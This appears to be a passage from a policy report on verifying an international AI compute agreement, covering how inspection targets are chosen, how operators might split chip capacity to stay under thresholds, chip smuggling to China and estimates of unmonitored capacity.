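The treaty requires random selection, weighted by geography, by what the OPCW knows about each plant, and by proposals from member states. Until 2008, a computer first picked a country, giving each the same chance, and then a plant within it. A country's only plant was therefore 100 times as likely to be chosen as any given plant in a country with 100. Inspectors spent much of their time in countries with very little chemical industry.

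The OPCW's current method, introduced for inspections from 2012, gives each plant a relevance score. The score is the number of production units raised to the power 1.5, multiplied by factors for the range of output, the type of product, the presence of phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and the time since the last visit. A plant that inspectors have never visited could score 1 if it has a single small unit making low-concern products. One with four units, medium output and the highest factors for product and chemistry would score 1,176. Plants producing more than 10,000 tonnes a year get no higher an output factor than the smallest plants, so the score does not simply measure size.

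The OPCW then divides each country's uninspected plants into thirds by score. It planned to draw 85% of first visits from the top third, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom. This concentrates inspections on the most relevant plants while leaving every plant some chance of being inspected.

A plant's chance of a visit still depends heavily on its country. Within each group, a country gets one point plus half the square root of its number of plants, and these points determine half of the weighting. A country with four plants gets 2 points, while a country with 400 gets 11. Based on that half alone, a plant in the country with four is 18 times as likely to receive a visit. The treaty also caps a country's annual visits, including those to some plants that handle listed chemicals, at three plus 5% of the plants it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower.

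In 2011 the OPCW expected 54% of visits to go to plants with high relevance scores. Its plan for 2022 allotted them 40%, which was below that expectation but above their 22% share of eligible plants, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). Most of the targeting came from the division into thirds. Within the top third, the score had little effect, and less relevant plants were even overrepresented, making up 14% of the candidates but 25% of those selected.

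Member states have disagreed about the method throughout. Some complained that inspectors kept returning to the same plants, and the OPCW changed its formula in 2019 to make this less common. Governments have never agreed on how their own proposals should affect which plants are selected, so after more than a decade the method was still officially interim.

They also disagree about the total. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, including those at plants handling listed chemicals. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation urged returning to that number. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Inspectors completed 200 in 2025, 130 of them at "other chemical production facilities", according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive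 Council* (2026). The Director-General warned that even the 2026 plan might not be feasible because of security problems, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

Negotiators of an AI agreement should be particularly wary of national caps because the industry is concentrated in a few countries. If 300 of the 600 hosts were in one country, the chemical formula would allow 18 visits there a year, compared with about 30 under a uniform draw. If ten of those 300 hosts were violators, the cap would lower the chance of visiting at least one of them in a year from about 65% to 47%.

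### Uniform, size-weighted and risk-weighted selection

With 60 visits and 1.2 million H100-equivalents in the middle tier, inspectors can make one visit for every 20,000 H100-equivalents. If they select hosts in proportion to capacity, they will visit the ten hosts with more than 20,000 every year. That leaves 50 visits for the other 590 hosts, which have 900,000 in total. A host with 1,000 has a 5.6% chance of a visit, and one with 10,000 has a 56% chance.

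Suppose a violator wants 10,000 chips and can choose which hosts to take over. The table shows the chance that inspectors will visit at least one host it takes over. The risk-weighted columns apply the OPCW's 85/10/5 division to three groups of 200 hosts.

| Hosts used by the violator | Uniform | Size-weighted | Risk-weighted, hosts in the top third | Risk-weighted, hosts in the bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
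| One with 10,000 chips | 10% | 56% | 26% | 1.5% |
| Two with 5,000 each | 19% | 48% | 44% | 3% |
| Ten with 1,000 each | 65% | 44% | 95% | 14% |

Under uniform selection, the violator will use one large host and face a 10% risk, whereas size weighting makes the risk at least 44% whichever hosts it uses. Uniform selection does better only against a violator that has to use many small hosts, perhaps because it can't find a larger one willing to cooperate.

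Risk weighting works well only if violators can't easily avoid looking suspicious. A chemical plant needs suitable equipment to make a nerve agent, and that equipment raises its score. AI chips are much more interchangeable, so a violator that knew the scoring formula could choose a host with a low score, such as a long-established one with many small customers, and run the prohibited work alongside theirs.

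Designers should therefore select most hosts by size and reserve a smaller number of visits for hosts with high risk scores. The score should rely on features that are hard to fake or that a violator needs, such as fast links between large groups of chips, a mismatch with a chip seller's records, or a single tenant that rents nearly everything. Keeping the score's exact weights secret would make them harder to exploit, but governments may suspect inspectors of using a secret formula to target their companies. To address this, inspectors could deposit a sealed copy of the formula before each draw and open it a year later. Visits prompted by specific evidence of a breach should have a separate budget, or they will use up the budget for random visits.

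### The rare serious violator

Random checks are hardest to defend in the case that matters most, when almost every host complies and one is doing something dangerous. Under uniform selection, inspectors would have an 8% chance of catching that host in a year and a 34% chance over five years. Even a guaranteed annual visit would usually come too late to stop it.

The criticism is correct that random inspections cannot be relied on to interrupt a violation, so hosts that could do intolerable harm between two visits belong in the upper tier. For smaller hosts, random inspections are justified by deterrence and by the cross-checks that inspectors apply to every declaration. A host that cheats has to keep its declaration consistent with the records of its chip sellers, electricity company and tenants, and it does not know which discrepancy will prompt an inspection.

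If inspectors visited 60 of the 600 hosts in a year and found no violations, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 36 of the 600 were violating. Thirty-five hosts of average size would have 70,000 H100-equivalents, more than 20 times the 3,200 needed to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Several consecutive years without findings would lower the upper bound of 36 hosts, but only for violations that continue from year to year.

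Random selection also cannot lead inspectors to undeclared sites. The OPCW reported in March 2026 that Syria's former government had withheld information about the extent of its chemical weapons programme, and that more than 100 locations might have been involved. Inspectors learned of some undeclared sites by interviewing experts who had worked for the old government, and they have visited 20 locations since March 2025.

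An AI agreement could encourage such people to come forward earlier by rewarding them. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays securities-fraud informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. At those rates, an employee whose report led to a $115 million penalty against an AI host could receive $11.5–34.5 million. Everyone who knew about the breach would have that incentive, including at hosts that inspectors had not chosen to visit.

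## Deterring operators from splitting capacity below the thresholds

Every tier boundary gives operators a reason to stay below it. A provider with 400,000 H100-equivalents could reorganise itself as eight companies with 50,000 each, and face occasional random visits instead of full accounting. A host with 5,000 could become six companies with fewer than 1,000 each and avoid inspection entirely. Neither would have to move any chips. Such splitting is a problem for any agreement with a size threshold, but a bigger one for inference than for training.

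### Why inference is easy to split

When chips at several sites train a model together, their copies of its parameters must stay in sync, so each site must regularly send its updates to the others. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of updates at one byte per parameter is 100 gigabytes, which takes more than two hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection.

Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 20 steps, then sends a compressed summary of what changed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes 150-fold compression, and at that level the same transfer takes just under a minute. Splitting still wastes computing, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. In Rahman's simulations, a run spread over 34 sites does about 37% as much useful work as it would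 in one building, and a run over 625 sites does about 15%.

Inference has no such penalty, because each site only has to receive a task and return text. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s produce 8,000 tokens a second. Even at 200 bytes per token, including overhead, that is only 13 megabits a second, and the average American household can upload at 57. As long as the model fits in each site's memory and the tasks are independent, 2,000 sites do about 2,000 times as much work as one. Deterrence therefore has to come from the expense and risk of running many sites, and from rules that make splitting pointless.

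### What each extra site costs

An operator with 32,000 H100-equivalents could run 320,000 copies of a model, or complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if the chips were well connected. To stay exempt, it would have to split those chips across at least 33 sites if sites with fewer than 1,000 chips are exempt, or 2,000 sites if the limit is 16 chips per site.

The chips cost about $1 billion whether or not the operator splits them among 2,000 small sites. If each site adds $50,000 a year for rent, an internet connection and repair visits, splitting adds $100 million a year, a tenth of the price of the chips. That would discourage most companies but not a determined government.

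The more sites an operator uses, the harder it is to keep them secret. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, about 15 of the 32,000 chips would fail each day, and someone would have to travel to a different site for almost every repair. Neighbours, landlords and electricians may also notice unusual activity. The table assumes that each site has a small, independent chance of being exposed each year, and that exposing one site exposes the whole effort.

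| Size of effort | Exempt sites | Sites needed | Chance of exposure if each site's risk is 0.1% | Chance of exposure if each site's risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 chips | Under 1,000 chips | 33 | 3% | 28% |
| 32,000 chips | Up to 16 chips | 2,000 | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 3,200 chips | Under 1,000 chips | 4 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 3,200 chips | Up to 16 chips | 200 | 18% | 87% |

A threshold of 1,000 chips does little to hinder a 3,200-chip effort, which can stay below it by using only four sites. A strict agreement that keeps this threshold would have to rely almost entirely on finding out who controls the sites.

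Inspecting one site may not expose the rest. Rahman says that it can yield evidence about the others, but also that some new training methods tolerate the loss of sites in the middle of a run. With inference, the other sites can keep running, or delete everything once they hear of the visit. Inspectors who suspect a network should therefore visit as many of its sites as they can on the same day.

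### How firms behave at tax thresholds

Tax authorities have long dealt with firms that try to look small. In 1995 Spain set up a special unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms on either side of the threshold pay the same taxes and submit the same paperwork, but the unit has more and better-qualified auditors per firm. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, used this threshold to study how firms respond to monitoring alone.

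In the 2015 working-paper version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez analysed the accounts of 285,570 firms that reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million in 1995–2007. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of firms at each level of revenue, leaving out levels near €6 million, and compared the curve with the actual numbers. Far more firms than expected reported revenue just under €6 million. Firms that might have responded to the threshold reduced their reported revenue by an average of about €94,000, or 1.6%. Among those that did respond, the average reduction was between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6–8.7%.

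These firms' reported spending on materials and wages suggests that many were hiding sales rather than turning down business to stay small. The clustering was also stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops and restaurants. Manufacturers and wholesalers had more to fear from extra auditors because sales to other businesses leave records that an auditor can check. AI hosts leave similar records with chip sellers and electricity companies, so they may be just as keen to avoid inspectors.

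Small Spanish firms could also get a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but the study found no clustering below the revenue limit for that rate. Avoiding auditors apparently mattered more to many firms than a large tax cut.

If AI hosts responded as strongly as the Spanish firms that hid revenue, those with up to about 1,090 chips would report fewer than 1,000. That loss would be minor, but splitting is more serious because it has no such limit. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez mention only anecdotal evidence of splitting in Spain, but Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, found a good deal of evidence for it in Japan.

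Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989 and let businesses with annual sales below 500 million yen, then about $3.3 million, use a simplified calculation that often reduced their bill. Large companies responded by turning departments into separate small companies. Onji (2006) compared the sizes of companies in corporate groups before and after the tax, using data on about 14,800 companies a year, then examined the newly founded ones. The tax influenced the founding of 10.7–12.7% of new group companies between July 1988 and March 1991. Most of the response came within a year and a half, and a saving of $10,000–25,000 a year per company was enough to cause it. Japanese law had provisions against such splitting, but companies could easily avoid them by how they arranged their shareholdings.

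A host that avoids inspection by splitting its capacity might save more than $25,000 a year, even if it has nothing to hide. Designers should therefore expect many innocent hosts to split within months, unless the rules make splitting useless from the first day.

### Counting what one owner controls

The basic remedy is to add up all the chips under common ownership or control. If one parent company owns six hosts with 900 chips each, the agreement treats them as a single host with 5,400 chips, and all six go into the middle tier. Operators then gain nothing by splitting only on paper, the kind of splitting that Onji found.

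The rule needs a test of control that operators cannot evade by transferring a few shares. Britain has one for businesses that divide themselves to avoid registering for value-added tax. According to HMRC's *Disaggregation*, part of the British tax authority's internal manual, officials must consider how close the businesses' financial, economic and organisational links are. Officials can then issue a notice of direction if each business makes taxable sales, those sales form part of a wider activity, and the total is large enough to require registration. Regulators applying a similar test to AI hosts could check who paid for the chips, whether the hosts serve the same customers, and whether they share staff, premises or software.

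Links between apparently separate businesses are hard to prove. HMRC's *Single Entity* covers cases in which tax officials say that such businesses are really one. The officials must prove this as a fact before a tribunal, and they have lost cases because they had too little information to refute even weak arguments. An inspectorate will often know less about a foreign host than a tax office knows about a local shop. An agreement could help by requiring hosts to declare their links in advance and making a false declaration a violation in itself. Where several strong links exist, it could also presume common control until the hosts show otherwise.

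A control rule catches subsidiaries and carelessly disguised front companies, but it misses independent hosts that all work for one customer and owners who hold shares in a friend's name. It also does little about governments, which can direct companies they don't own.

### Counting chips that work together

A second way to add up chips is by what they do. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does this, and in April 2026 their institute changed the draft to make splitting harder.

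The original definition applied the 16-chip limit to chips in one place, chips with connections totalling more than 25 gigabits a second, and chips networked to perform workloads together. The drafters chose that speed because it is slower than the links inside AI data centres but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or ordinary business.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why inspectors would struggle to enforce the draft's existing ban on training across many small sites that work together. A developer could put thousands of chips in sites that each stayed below the limit. If inspectors found one site, its operator could deny any connection with the others. The drafters had assumed that ordinary internet connections were too slow for training, but Rahman's simulations suggest otherwise. The simulations assume that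 the developer has two years, connections of 100 megabits a second, and at most 16 H100-equivalents at each site.

| Training run (operations) | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

Rahman estimates that about a fifth as much computing, well organised in one building, would produce a model as good as the one from the largest simulated run. The simulations also go far beyond what anyone has tried. The largest published model trained with these methods, Covenant-72B, used less than 10²⁴ operations, and some simulated runs have up to 250 times as many copies of the model as the experiments behind the calculations.

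Part of the problem was that the limit counted only arithmetic speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips amount to just under 16 H100-equivalents, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, while 16 H100s have 1,280. With more memory, a site can train a larger model on its own and avoid the most wasteful forms of splitting. MIRI therefore added "or accelerator memory" to the definition. A cluster now counts if it exceeds 16 H100s in arithmetic speed or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

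MIRI reported in April that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. In the full report, published in May, Rahman again finds that a model of equal quality requires about five times as many sites, but puts the extra cost of a 10²⁵ run at roughly 50%. The largest model that fits on an unregistered site falls from 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Rahman rates the limit as moderately effective against both governments and others, with little burden on honest users, because a typical server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory.

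These results do not apply directly to inference. The fivefold increase arises because a training site needs memory for much more than the parameters, and because training a small model for too long wastes computing. A site that only runs a model needs far less memory. At one byte per parameter, even a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 of the 1,280 gigabytes, leaving some room for conversations.

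For inference, the effect depends on the chip. Under the old rule, a host could keep 107 of Nvidia's H20s at one exempt site. The memory limit reduces that to 13, so the host would need about eight times as many sites. With H200s, the number per site falls from 16 to nine. But a host can still keep 16 H100s at each site, so a 32,000-chip effort would need 2,000 sites under either version. The amendment usefully removes the advantage of chips with unusually large memories, but it does not deter fragmentation in general.

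Other limits on connections are even less useful for inference. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* acknowledges that low-communication training threatens the main assumption behind them. Copies of a model that work separately hardly communicate. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but warns that competent adversaries could disguise it. Rahman rates such monitoring as almost worthless even against distributed training.

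A better test for inference is whether the chips get their work from a common source. If 50 sites receive tasks from one controller and send the results back to it, they are one operation, however slow their connections are. Inspectors might establish this from the software on the machines, payments, or staff login accounts. The test would also cover people who pool their chips without a common owner. Kryś, Sharma and Egan call this arrangement decentralised, and distinguish it from one developer spreading work over several clusters. The test would miss a group that keeps its controller on a machine inspectors never see.

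### Reports from sellers, landlords and marketplaces

An operator that splits its capacity across small sites still has to obtain chips, and the seller may see a pattern that isn't visible at any single site. For example, forty new companies might each order 15 chips but share a bank, delivery agent or telephone number. The agreement could require sellers to register every sale, however small, and to report buyers that appear to be linked.

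*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry that would track chips from the factory, record everyone who has held them and check buyers' identities. Splitting capacity does little to help an operator evade such a registry, because the total number of chips stays the same. Splitting a training run makes evasion harder, since the operator needs more chips to make up for the lost efficiency. Rahman rates a registry that can verify chips' locations as highly effective against non-state groups and moderately effective against states.

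A trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a coded request and timing the response. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Inspectors could then see that 600 chips registered to 40 companies are all in one warehouse. But existing chips lack this feature and most could not have it added later, so chips already in use would remain a gap in monitoring for years. Operators could also mix old unregistered chips with new ones.

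Landlords and electricity companies can report who pays for space and power, which should work for sites with hundreds of chips. But a site with 16 chips draws about 16 kilowatts, which an ordinary workshop might use, and requiring reports on every such customer would produce far more names than anyone could investigate.

A customer could use a compute marketplace, which rents out spare chips from many small hosts, to assemble thousands of chips without dealing with any host directly. Only the marketplace would know the customer's total, so it should count as the host for everything it rents out and report customers whose total is large.

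Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe how combining such reports from cloud companies could expose developers who divide a training run among several accounts or companies. Each cloud company would measure the total operations, speed and internal bandwidth of every large job, and flag those that could be training. A central body would then add up each customer's flagged jobs, combining those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total passed the legal limit, someone would inspect. Because small jobs can add up to more than the limit, cloud companies would have to flag jobs as small as about a hundredth of it.

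The method assumes fewer than ten cloud companies, which is reasonable for frontier training, but the illustrative population has 640 providers in the upper and middle tiers alone. Seferis and Fist also note that their method fails when the parts of a job exchange almost no data. Inference normally works this way. An inference regime would have to drop the data-exchange test and add up everything a tenant rents, which would also combine the jobs of many ordinary businesses.

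### Checking who the customer is

Adding up a tenant's capacity requires hosts to know who the tenant is. Banks already have to identify their customers, and several proposals would extend that duty to companies that rent out chips.

Identity checks work better for training than for inference. *Beyond Training* points out that a training customer is usually a large organisation that commits to a long job, while inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. One person can also pose as thousands of users. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring a training run, because the requests may contain medical questions or private letters.

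A sensible compromise is to identify only customers who rent whole machines or buy very large volumes of output. The identity checks still have to begin far below the tier boundary. If hosts checked only tenants with more than 100 chips, a customer could rent 90 from each of 356 hosts and assemble 32,000 without being identified. If checks began at eight chips, the size of one ordinary server, the same customer would need more than 4,500 separate rentals to avoid them.

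Checks at that level would catch customers who use their own names or reuse a bank account or address. They would miss good forgeries, and front companies whose directors are real people who don't know what the chips are for. They also don't cover operators that run an open-weight model on their own chips.

### Visits below the boundary and rewards for informers

Operators that want to avoid inspection tend to keep their capacity just below a threshold, so inspectors should reserve some visits for operators in that range. Inspectors would only need to count the chips and establish who controls them, so operators in the lower tier would remain exempt from checks on what their chips run.

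Suppose sales records show 83 operators with 800–1,000 chips, of which 33 secretly belong to one effort. Visiting ten of the 83 at random each year would have a 99.6% chance of reaching at least one of the 33. The effort could avoid this by using sites with 500 chips, but it would then need 64 sites. The visits thus push operators towards smaller and more numerous sites, which are harder to keep secret. However, an inspector who reaches one of the 33 may still not recognize it as part of the effort, because the inspector will find a legal number of chips and perhaps a convincing director.

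Insiders could reveal that seemingly separate sites are under common control. Rahman considers rewards for whistleblowers especially suitable against distributed operations, because hundreds of sites need many people to buy, install and maintain the equipment. Rewards also work immediately, with existing chips. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips. A similar programme could reward reports of hidden common control.

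The number of potential informers may grow more slowly than the number of sites. A technician who replaces one of the 16 chips at a site sees nothing unusual, and may never learn that 1,999 similar sites exist. The people who run the controller, pay the bills and set up the companies do know, but there may be only a few dozen of them. Rewards for informers should be large enough to tempt that group. Rewards will work less well where the operator is a government, which can threaten its employees and their families. Rahman rates their effectiveness as high against non-state groups but low against states.

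### Making splitting an offence

Inspectors who find that an operator has split its capacity may be unable to prove what the chips were running. An agreement can avoid this problem by prohibiting the split itself.

American law addresses a similar problem with cash. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who wanted to avoid the reports began making several smaller deposits instead. The U.S. Code, in *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to divide a transaction to evade these reports, to attempt to do so, or to help someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender does it while breaking another law or as part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. Prosecutors don't have to show that the money came from crime.

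A comparable rule for AI would prohibit dividing chips, purchases or rentals to evade a threshold, and would apply to lawyers, sellers and landlords who knowingly help. It would make a penalty more likely because the evidence of splitting is in contracts and bank records, which survive after the chips stop running. Under the condition given earlier, an operator with an 8% chance of being caught must face a penalty 11.5 times its gain. If records of splitting raised that chance to 50%, a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough.

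The cash law has also done a great deal of harm to honest people. The inspector general who oversees the American tax authority (TIGTA) audited cases from 2012–2015 in which agents had seized money because of suspicious deposits. The funds were legal in 91% of the 278 investigations where auditors could determine the source (TIGTA, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, 2017). The owners included jewellers, restaurants and petrol stations. Agents had seized $17.3 million in 231 cases where the auditors found no tax violation either (ABA Banking Journal, *Watchdog*, 2017).

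Agents had generally relied on the pattern of deposits and questioned the owners only afterwards. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations for keeping deposits below $10,000, and in most of those cases the auditors found no sign that anyone had looked into the explanations. The Department of Justice had encouraged "quick hits", in which agents could seize property and settle quickly, over slower cases against drug traffickers and money launderers. The tax authority changed its policy in 2014, and later wrote to about 1,800 owners inviting them to ask for their money back.

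### Protecting honest small operators

Most of the operators an AI inspectorate flags for splitting capacity could be innocent, because split operations are rare and honest small operators are common. Suppose there are 10,000 honest small operators and 33 front companies. If a rule for spotting linked buyers flags 30 of the front companies and 2% of the honest operators, 87% of the 230 flagged operators are innocent. A flag therefore justifies a letter asking for an explanation, and perhaps a visit, but not a seizure.

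Staying below the threshold should not in itself be an offence. A university that buys 900 chips instead of 1,100 to avoid the paperwork has done nothing wrong, and it has 200 fewer chips that could be misused. A violation should require that one person or group directs the chips at several sites, that the total is above the threshold, and that they split the chips to avoid monitoring. Operators who are unsure could ask for a ruling in advance.

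The definition of control affects honest operators most. If owning a tenth of a company counted as control, an investment fund with 10% stakes in 50 start-ups would put them all in the middle tier, even if it had never told any of them what to run. Hospitals that share a purchasing office would have a similar problem. The power to decide what the chips do is a fairer test of control than investment or shared suppliers, but it is harder to check.

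Adding up what each tenant rents across hosts reduces privacy even when nobody is accused. A register of those rentals would show which start-ups are growing, and possibly which agencies are building something secret. Seferis and Fist suggest that cloud companies report customers by code instead of name. Each customer's code has to be the same at every host, or nobody can add up the totals, so some body must hold the list that connects codes with names. Within one country, a regulator could keep the list and release a name only when a total passed the limit. That would do little to reassure a rival government that suspected the regulator of hiding a state project. The rival would want to choose some codes at random and see the names behind them, and those tenants would lose their privacy without having done anything to prompt the check.

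## Measuring what remains unmonitored

Inspectors can't count chips they can't locate, so they have to estimate the number missing by subtraction. They start with every AI chip that factories have produced, then subtract those that owners have retired and those whose holders they have verified. To get the unmonitored total, they then add the chips they can locate but whose use they can't verify.

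### Small differences between large numbers

The number of missing chips is small compared with the totals used to calculate it, so a modest error in any total can exceed the result. Suppose chip makers in the illustrative world have produced 21.2 million H100-equivalents and owners have retired 1 million. That leaves 20.2 million in use. Inspectors know of 20 million in the three tiers, so 200,000 are missing.

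Suppose the production figure could be wrong by 3% (636,000 chips), retirements by 200,000 and known holdings by 40,000. If these errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 670,000. The number of missing chips could be anywhere from zero to 870,000. Factory serial numbers might reduce the production error to 0.1%, and inspectors who watched owners scrap their chips might reduce the retirement error to 50,000. The combined error would be about 67,000, and the range would narrow to between 133,000 and 267,000.

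Chips in transit also look like missing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns the world's AI chips, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. After a sale, chips can take weeks or months to start running. If makers ship 3 million H100-equivalents a quarter, a one-month delay means that a million have left the factory but have not yet been declared by a host. Inspectors therefore need the date of every transfer as well as the quantity.

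Chip retirement figures are partly guesswork. Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave assumes that the company retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023. Under an agreement, an owner could remove chips from the calculation by reporting them as scrapped while continuing to run them.

### Four parts of the residual

The residual has four parts, which inspectors have to estimate in different ways:

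- Upper-tier error is capacity at the largest providers that compute accounting cannot explain.
- Undetected misuse in the middle tier is capacity that declared hosts use for prohibited work without inspectors noticing.
- The lower tier is all the capacity of exempt operators, most of whom are probably honest.
- Chips that never entered the regime include smuggled chips, hidden chips and old ones that nobody declared.

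An estimate of unmonitored capacity should count each chip only once. If a large cloud company conceals a whole building, for example, its chips should be counted with those that never entered the monitoring regime, because no accounting of the declared sites could reveal them.

### What ownership data can establish

Public data give a rough idea of how many chips could be missing. Epoch traced all but 4.5 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its count to particular companies. Both figures are probably in H100-equivalents, Epoch's usual unit. Of the 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect investigators could trace much of this, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They use that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest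 hidden cluster.

Epoch estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and divides the total among customers rather than tracing individual chips to their owners. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that half using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on equipment and buildings. CoreWeave publishes its power capacity in megawatts, which Epoch converts into chips. It estimates that the company was running 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. Epoch has no full breakdown by owner for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity.

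Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are and who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so most of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use appears under other companies' names. A newer dataset maps chips by country, which is still far less precise than a list of addresses. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

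The 20.2 million figure is also out of date. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would exceed 60 million within a year. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the known stock. Most of the uncertainty about ownership concerns the remaining third.

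### Chips smuggled to China

Sales records can be wrong about where chips end up. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved many there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

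Epoch's researchers made this estimate in two ways. First, they added up the chips allegedly diverted to China in cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total: one involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000), and the other involves chips apparently missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000). The researchers reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000.

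Second, they estimated sales inside China. They multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells per year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips. They then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. As Epoch AI acknowledges, averaging also narrowed the range, although some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates.

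The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. If 200,000 of the alleged chips reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, while 10% would imply 2 million. Epoch chose a median rate of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other researchers have produced similar totals, including 452,000 H100-equivalents from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the ChinaTalk estimate and Epoch's resale figure both draw on the same earlier study of smuggling in 2024.

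Later evidence could lower or raise the total for the cases in Epoch's list. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, the total falls to about 171,000. But Grunewald also reports a newer allegation that about 240,000 banned chips were shipped into China through Chinese companies, possibly including some of Megaspeed's.

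Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the total much higher in *No Red Flags*, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Epoch's ratio for a large site with recent chips is about 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which would make the total roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents. This is near the top of Epoch's range, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026. The three work at SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, and much of the data behind their figure is private.

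Public trade statistics give some support to the higher estimates. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues suspect AI chips because the average recorded value is $350,000–450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined trade and company data with Chinese government records and identified university purchases as another likely route.

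Inspectors could similarly compare the power a buyer's orders would need with the power available to it. Grunewald cites a Bangkok company that reportedly received servers needing more than 100 megawatts, when Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

Not all smuggled chips belong in the residual. The Chinese government could declare them when it joined an agreement, and inspectors could then monitor them like any others. But other countries would have no reliable sales records to check the declaration against. If China declared 500,000 smuggled chips, nobody could tell from Epoch's range whether it had declared them all or hidden another million.

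### How small a site can be and still be found

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents may occupy only 2,000 square metres, but it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through tall cooling towers or large chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000 square metre building is conspicuous.

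| H100-equivalents | Typical cooling | What else looks similar from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units, for a site that fits in a 12-metre container | A large share of commercial buildings |

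The experimental evidence is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). With so few small sites in the sample, a method that finds up to about half of such sites could still have missed all four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

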